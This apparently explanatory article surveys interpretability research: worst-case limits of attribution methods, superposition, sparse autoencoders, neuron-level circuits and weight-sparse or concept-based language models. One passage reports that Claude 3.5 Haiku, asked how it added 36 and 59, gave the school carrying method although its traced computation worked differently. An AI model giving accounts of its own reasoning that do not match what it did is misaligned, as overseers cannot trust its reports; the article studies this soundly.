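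Now suppose a user must decide between two claims about how the model responds to one input near the case, such as "raising it increases the output" and "raising it reduces the output". The user sees the attribution and applies any rule they like, even one that involves chance. The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability, among all models for which the first claim is true, that it picks the first claim. Its specificity is the lowest probability, among all models for which the second claim is true, that it picks the second. The theorem is that

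$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and always choosing the first claim gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The total is 1 in both cases. No rule based on the attribution has a higher total, so in the worst case such a rule is no better than guessing.

### How the proof works

Four small models show the main idea. Each takes one input and outputs 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$. Inputs from 0.9 to 1.1 count as near the case $x = 1$.

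| Model | Formula up to 0.9 | Formula above 0.9 | Score at $x = 1$ | Change in output if $x$ rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | $x$ | 1 | +0.1 |
| B | $5x/3$ | $6 - 5x$ | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | $10x/9$ | $1$ | 1 | 0 |
| D | $5x/9$ | $5 - 5x$ | 0 | −0.5 |

A and B have the same score, so a rule based only on the score must treat them alike. If the rule picks "raising it increases the output" with probability $p$, it is right about A with probability $p$ and right about B with probability $1 - p$. These two probabilities add up to 1 for any such rule.

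The general proof constructs such pairs for any two claims. It gives each model the behaviour that its claim requires near the case, then bends the function further away until the output at the baseline produces the desired score. With several inputs, linearity makes it possible to do this for one input while leaving the others alone. The bending takes very little. Model B needs only one ReLU unit:

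$$\tfrac{5}{3}x - \tfrac{20}{3}\max(0,\ x - 0.9)$$

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. The first is recourse, advising a person how to get a different outcome. If the output were a loan score, an applicant judged by model B would see a positive attribution for this input, raise the input and get a lower loan score. The second is finding spurious inputs, which the model should not be using. Integrated Gradients gives the input a high attribution in model C, although small changes to it have no effect on the output, and an attribution of zero in model D, although small changes have a large effect.

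The theorem is about worst cases, so it does not imply that attributions are usually misleading. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for some simple models, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. This happens even for $x^2$. If the comparison cases are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output is ⅓ and SHAP's score is $x^2 - ⅓$. At $x = 0.5$ the score is −0.08, but the slope is +1. The score and the slope have opposite signs over half the range.

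These failures don't require redundant or noisy data. They are separate from the limit that Caraker and colleagues proved for rankings of correlated inputs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* also criticises Integrated Gradients and SHAP for giving credit to suppressors, which is another separate problem.

### Running the model on changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly, then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. If the question is whether raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 helps, running the model at both values is enough to tell A from B. DeGrave and colleagues did this kind of test when they swapped markers on chest X-rays.

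The number of model runs needed for a check depends on the question. A model can behave differently between the points someone checks, and inputs can matter in combination. With two values per input, 10 inputs have 1,024 combinations and 20 have more than a million. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for 10 inputs in one example, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An exhaustive check is impossible for photographs, so the user has to choose a narrower question, such as the effect of one patch. Integrated Gradients usually needs no more than a few hundred passes because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the inputs at once, although Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly non-linear translation network. Checking also requires access to the model, which a rejected loan applicant is unlikely to have.

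### When a plain gradient is enough

The theorem does not apply to a plain gradient, because a plain gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient works for the local question. At $x = 1$ the gradients of models A to D are 1, −5, 0 and −5, which correctly predict how the outputs change as $x$ rises to 1.1. For the function $x - \sin(2\pi x)$, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.53 over that range, and the actual fall is 0.49.

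But the gradient alone does not show how far its prediction holds. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set than the model's output for that case does alone. A set of functions is more complex if it can fit random noise better. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient at one point is not informative, because the function's slope can change right next to that point. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees in general, but informative for shallow ones.

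The gradient becomes informative if the model's gradients and curvature are known to be low. If the slope changes by at most $c$ per unit of $x$, then raising the input by $h$ changes the output by

$$h \times \text{slope} \;\pm\; \tfrac12 c h^2$$

For $x - \sin(2\pi x)$, $c$ is about 39.5. When $h$ is 0.1, the predicted fall is 0.5 and the margin is ±0.2, so the output must fall. When $h$ is 0.3, the predicted fall is 1.6 and the margin is ±1.8, so the gradient doesn't determine whether the output rises or falls.

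Günther and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose how simple or robust a model is, or to give explanations that hold for a whole region around a case. They doubt that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives some people a right to an explanation, without such information.

### How much do real models resemble the worst case?

Seeing scores for many cases removes some of the ambiguity. SHAP's scores for model B, computed at every value of $x$, would trace the function, including its fall after 0.9. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *InstaSHAP* that SHAP's scores, taken together as a function of all the inputs, can be used to answer every question about a class of models if and only if those models contain no interactions between inputs.

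At (2, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), $x_1x_2$ and $1.5x_1 + x_2$ both output 6, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each input a score of 3 for either function. These scores don't reflect how differently the functions depend on $x_1$. Setting it to 0 lowers the first output to 0 but the second only to 3.

Enouen and Liu draw a practical test from their theorem. A user trains an additive model, which sums a separate function of each input, on the same data as the original model. If the additive model is as accurate as the original, SHAP can generally be trusted on those data. They expect this to work for simpler data tables, but in their experiment on classifying birds in photographs, the additive model was much less accurate.

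The output of an ordinary photograph classifier probably doesn't change more gradually than that of a model built to defeat an attribution. Ilyas and colleagues could change such a classifier's answer by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, so the output can change sharply close to a photograph, while a black baseline is far away. Networks trained to resist such alterations come closer to meeting the condition that Günther and colleagues set for gradients.

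Attributions can also be useful without answering the questions the theorem covers. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This led the researchers to inspect the network's design, and they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not tell those atoms apart.

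## Tracing a language model's decision through its neurons

Integrated Gradients works for hidden units as well as inputs, so a researcher can use it to ask which neurons led a language model to write "are" instead of "is". But a list of neurons explains the decision only if someone can tell what each neuron responds to. In some image classifiers, many neurons each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

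### Three features in two hidden units

Their explanation is superposition. A network can store more features than it has units if each feature is represented by a direction, meaning a particular combination of unit values, instead of by its own unit. A layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

To find out when training leads to superposition, Elhage and colleagues built a small network that squeezes a list of numbers $x$ into fewer hidden units $h$ and then tries to recover it:

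$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each number in $x$ stands for a feature that a larger network might have computed, and is either 0 (inactive) or a random value between 0 and 1. Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature. The loss is the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance.

Suppose there are three equally important features and two hidden units. One solution is to point the three directions 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and set $b$ to zero. Each active feature then lowers the totals of the other two by half its own value.

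| Features with value 1 | Hidden units | Totals before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference and the output is exactly right. When two are active, each comes out at half its value. When all three are active, the hidden units have the same values as when none are.

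The second hidden unit is positive for the second feature and negative for the third, and these two features may be unrelated.

Whether this arrangement has a lower loss than one feature per unit depends on $p$, the probability that a feature is active. The average loss of this arrangement is $\tfrac38p^2 + \tfrac18p^3$. If two features have a unit each and the network always outputs the average value of the third, the loss is $\tfrac13p - \tfrac14p^2$. In a third arrangement, one feature has its own unit and the other two share the remaining unit in opposite directions, with a loss of $\tfrac13p^2$.

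| How often each feature is active | One unit each, third feature dropped | Three directions 120° apart | One unit for one feature, one shared by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.109 | 0.083 |
| A tenth of the time | 0.031 | 0.0039 | 0.0033 |

The readable arrangement has the lowest loss if the features are always active, but about nine times the loss of the best shared arrangement if they are rare. So units that are hard to read can give a lower training loss.

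Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on five features of differing importance. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had hidden units.

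In this small network, rotating all the directions together changes the hidden values but not the output, so its individual units have no special role. A language model's neurons do, because each has its own activation function, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. This effect competes with superposition, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

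### Looking for the directions with a second network

If a feature is a direction, a second network can search for the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the values of one layer. Unlike the autoencoder in the picture-drawing experiments, it has a middle layer much wider than its input, but the training penalises it for having many units active at once. For layer values $h$, the middle units are

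$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and the autoencoder rebuilds $h$ as a weighted sum of directions, one for each active unit.

An autoencoder with three middle units can use the three directions above as its weights. It turns the hidden values (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0), so the second feature has its own unit. But no autoencoder can distinguish all three features being active from none being active, because the hidden values are the same in both cases. The method therefore needs features that are rarely active together. In a real model, researchers label each middle unit by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

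Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list several drawbacks of autoencoders. An autoencoder never reconstructs a layer's activations perfectly, which leaves an error that nobody can interpret. One concept may split across several units, and a unit for a specific concept may take over some cases that belong to a more general unit. Researchers who follow a model through training also need extra computation to keep the autoencoder up to date.

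### Estimating the effect of changing a neuron

Suppose a model must predict whether "are" or "is" follows "The parents". Let $m$ be the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", and suppose one neuron has the value 3 on this input but 1 on "The parent". To measure how much this difference matters, a researcher can run the model on "The parents", set the neuron to 1, recompute the later layers, and see how much $m$ changes.

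This takes one run for every neuron, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has about 459,000 of them at each position in the text. A single backward pass gives an estimate for all of them at once:

$$\text{change in } m \;\approx\; (v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v$ is the neuron's value. If the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8. This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it treats $m$ as a straight line in $v$. It fails when the line bends between the old value and the new one.

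| How $m$ depends on the neuron | Change in the neuron | Estimated change in $m$ | Actual change in $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4v$ | 3 to 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| $\max(0,\,v-2)$ | 1 to 5 | 0 | +3 |
| $1 - e^{-5v}$ | 1 to 0 | −0.034 | −0.993 |

With $\max(0, v-2)$, a later unit is off at the old value, so the gradient is zero even though raising $v$ above 2 would switch the unit on. The last row shows the saturation problem that Integrated Gradients addresses.

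Accurate estimates for single neurons can also mislead when added up. If two neurons both have the value 1 and $m$ is the smaller of 1 and their sum, removing either one leaves $m$ at 1, so both estimates are correctly zero. But removing both lowers $m$ to 0. Researchers therefore use the estimates to find promising neurons, then change those neurons together in the actual model.

Integrated Gradients corrects both errors in the table by averaging the gradient over several points between the old value and the new one. But it needs several backward passes, and Arora and colleagues describe it as noisy in deep models. They prefer RelP, which needs one backward pass through a simplified copy of the model. For a given text, the copy holds certain quantities constant, including the attention weights and part of each activation function.

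Llama's activation function multiplies a neuron's total input $z$ by the logistic function of $z$. At $z = 2$, the logistic function is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, so the first-order estimate of the change in output from setting $z$ to 0 is −2.18, but the actual change is −1.76. Treating 0.881 as a constant makes the estimate exactly equal to the actual change.

RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on its neurons. Gradient × input counts such a product twice, so the halving restores completeness. However, RelP's estimate leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing which words the model attends to.

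### Neurons against autoencoder features

Many researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders because they expected circuits made of neurons to be too large to study. (A circuit is the part of a network that produces one particular behaviour.) Arora and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on a standard benchmark for subject-verb agreement. Its sentences follow four templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" instead of "has". For each template, the test works as follows:

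1. Score every neuron on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Keep the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit.
3. Replace the values of all the other neurons with their averages, and measure on 40 new pairs how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains.
4. Replace the circuit's neurons instead, and check that the preference disappears.

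With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons got nearly perfect results in both checks, and circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. The pattern was similar in two versions of Google's Gemma 2.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because researchers counted entries in a shared list of numbers instead of the neurons themselves. The neurons in a layer add their results to this list. In Arora and colleagues' tests, circuits made from these entries were about 100 times larger than circuits made from neurons.

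On a benchmark that scores connections between larger parts of the model, RelP was no better than plain change in activation × gradient. Both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of Integrated Gradients and 0.74 for a random choice.

Arora and colleagues also traced the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's values by a constant to see how the model's answer changed. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

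A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. At the subject of the sentences about secretaries, the highest-scoring neuron activates negatively for plural subjects in English and positively, though less cleanly, for what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. It clearly affects agreement, but "plural neuron" would be an incomplete description. Keeping more than 80% of the model's preference also took about 100,000 connections. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their result weakens the case for autoencoders as a way to get small circuits, but it does not show that single neurons are clean features.

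### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to study Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. This tool replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features trained to reproduce what the neurons compute. For each prompt, the researchers traced how these features influence one another and the output. They then tested these findings by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

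Researchers found two sets of features working in parallel when a language model adds 36 and 59. One set tracks rough size, and in it a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other set tracks the exact last digit, and in it a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

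When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method people learn at school.

| Step | Path that the researchers traced | Method that the model described |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | A feature for the pair 6 and 9 favours sums that end in 5 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| Carrying | No such step | Carry the 1 |
| Tens | Features for rough sizes favour sums near 92 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |

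The description is arithmetically correct and partly matches the traced path, because both handle the last digits separately. But the traced path gets the tens digit from a rough estimate of the whole sum, not by adding the tens digits and a carried 1. When the researchers traced the answer again in the longer conversation that included this question, they found the same features.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to calculate without such examples. Training lowers the loss on the text of an explanation and on the answer to a sum, but neither loss depends on whether the explanation matches the calculation. The model's account is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

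The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside ordinary sums. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, the model has to predict the year 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it affected other features strongly enough to change the prediction. An estimate that counted only the direct effect would have missed most of the feature's importance.

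The absence of a carrying step is less certain than the steps that the researchers found and tested, because their method leaves out part of the calculation. It copies the model's attention weights without explaining them, and it fills the gap between the replacement model and the original with error terms that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. According to Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

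Llama's neurons handle addition in a similar way. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit from 0 to 9, they found a neuron whose attribution separated sums ending in that digit from the others with an AUC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1, which is equally informative. Other neurons tracked the tens digit or whether the sum was even. The last-digit neurons follow a repeating cycle, as the clock method does in small networks, but this alone does not show that Llama uses sines and cosines.

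### Forcing most weights to zero

All these methods try to interpret a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues changed the training instead. They trained small transformers on Python code with a standard optimiser, but after every step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of non-zero weights fell gradually during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This makes it harder for a neuron to mix many unrelated features, because it has few connections.

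They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations, such as whether a string in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when every other part of the model was fixed at its average value. When a sparse model and an ordinary one had the same training loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections.

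The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list should end with one square bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, so a large average indicates a list inside a list. Because the average shrinks in a long list, the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake. This is good evidence that the description is faithful, because it led the researchers to an error that nobody had looked for.

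Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but raised its loss. When Gao and colleagues made the model larger and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, both the loss and the circuits improved. This fits the idea behind superposition that an ordinary network roughly imitates a much larger one with few connections. But training and running these sparse models takes so much computation that the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They trained other sparse models to mirror existing ordinary ones, which might get around these limits, but the results are preliminary.

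### Describing one weight at a time

A small circuit explains how a model does one task, but a weight in that circuit may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether one short description could cover everything a single weight does. They set the weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules for when the weight matters. A typical rule is "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

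A rule scores well if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers most of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else recovers little. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, that recovers 90% of the damage. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, that recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A rule passes if its score is at least 0.75 and it applies to no more than half of the text.

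| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Weights that pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. The strict test lowers every figure, but it lowers the ordinary models' figures far more, so much of their apparent readability came from chance patterns in the text. The abstract's range of 12% to 31% for sparse models is higher than the strict test supports.

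Even in the sparse models, then, most non-zero weights have no reliable short description. Some may have a role that the rules cannot express, because a rule can refer only to nearby words, not to meaning. A rule also predicts only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

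Drori, who trained the two models on simple stories, raised a different concern in the 2026 post *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*: a search for the smallest circuit that does a task could, in principle, find one that works differently from the full model. The error that Gao and colleagues predicted in the full model is evidence that this did not happen with the bracket circuit.

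### Building named concepts into the model

Guide Labs, an AI company, tried to make only one stage of the model readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that learns by filling in hidden words. Just before the layer that computes the logits, an extra module represents the text using concepts from a library of more than 33,000. The researchers built this library by condensing tags extracted from millions of documents, then trained an annotator that used it to label over a trillion words and word fragments. Training rewards Steerling-8B for predicting these labels as well as the missing words.

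Madsen and colleagues object that most attributions explain a model that was never trained to make the explanation valid. They treat a faithful attribution as a "trained interface" to the model rather than a description made afterwards. Its variables, the changes a person can make to them and the labels they carry must all be tied to the calculation that produces the prediction. The usual test of faithfulness checks whether changing the named inputs or units has the predicted effect, but Madsen and colleagues also require training to give the units their meaning.

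The model meets part of this requirement by making each logit a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. If a concept such as "contract law" contributes 3.5 to a word's logit of 6, removing that contribution lowers the logit to 2.5. The first-order estimate is exact at this step because the sum is linear.

Throughout its training, Steerling-8B processed text with hidden words, so a missing word is not unusual input. Hiding a word is therefore a fair way to measure what the word contributes.

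But the sum explains only the last step. It does not show how the ordinary transformer body computes how strongly each concept is present. If the body marked a text as "contract law" because of an irrelevant phrase, the contribution of 3.5 would still be exact. The model can also use unnamed information through the unlabelled concepts and the remainder.

Madsen and colleagues claim that this form of readability reduces performance only slightly. They trained models of four types, with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. For the same computation, models with the module had slightly higher loss, and the difference did not grow with scale. Their measures of readability, such as how accurately the model predicts concepts, improved as the models grew. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size that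 had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the developers' own results on measures that they defined.

The claim is consistent with the large tradeoff that Gao and colleagues found. Their method restricts every connection in the network, while Madsen and colleagues restrict only the last step and leave the transformer body free to mix features in any way that lowers the loss.
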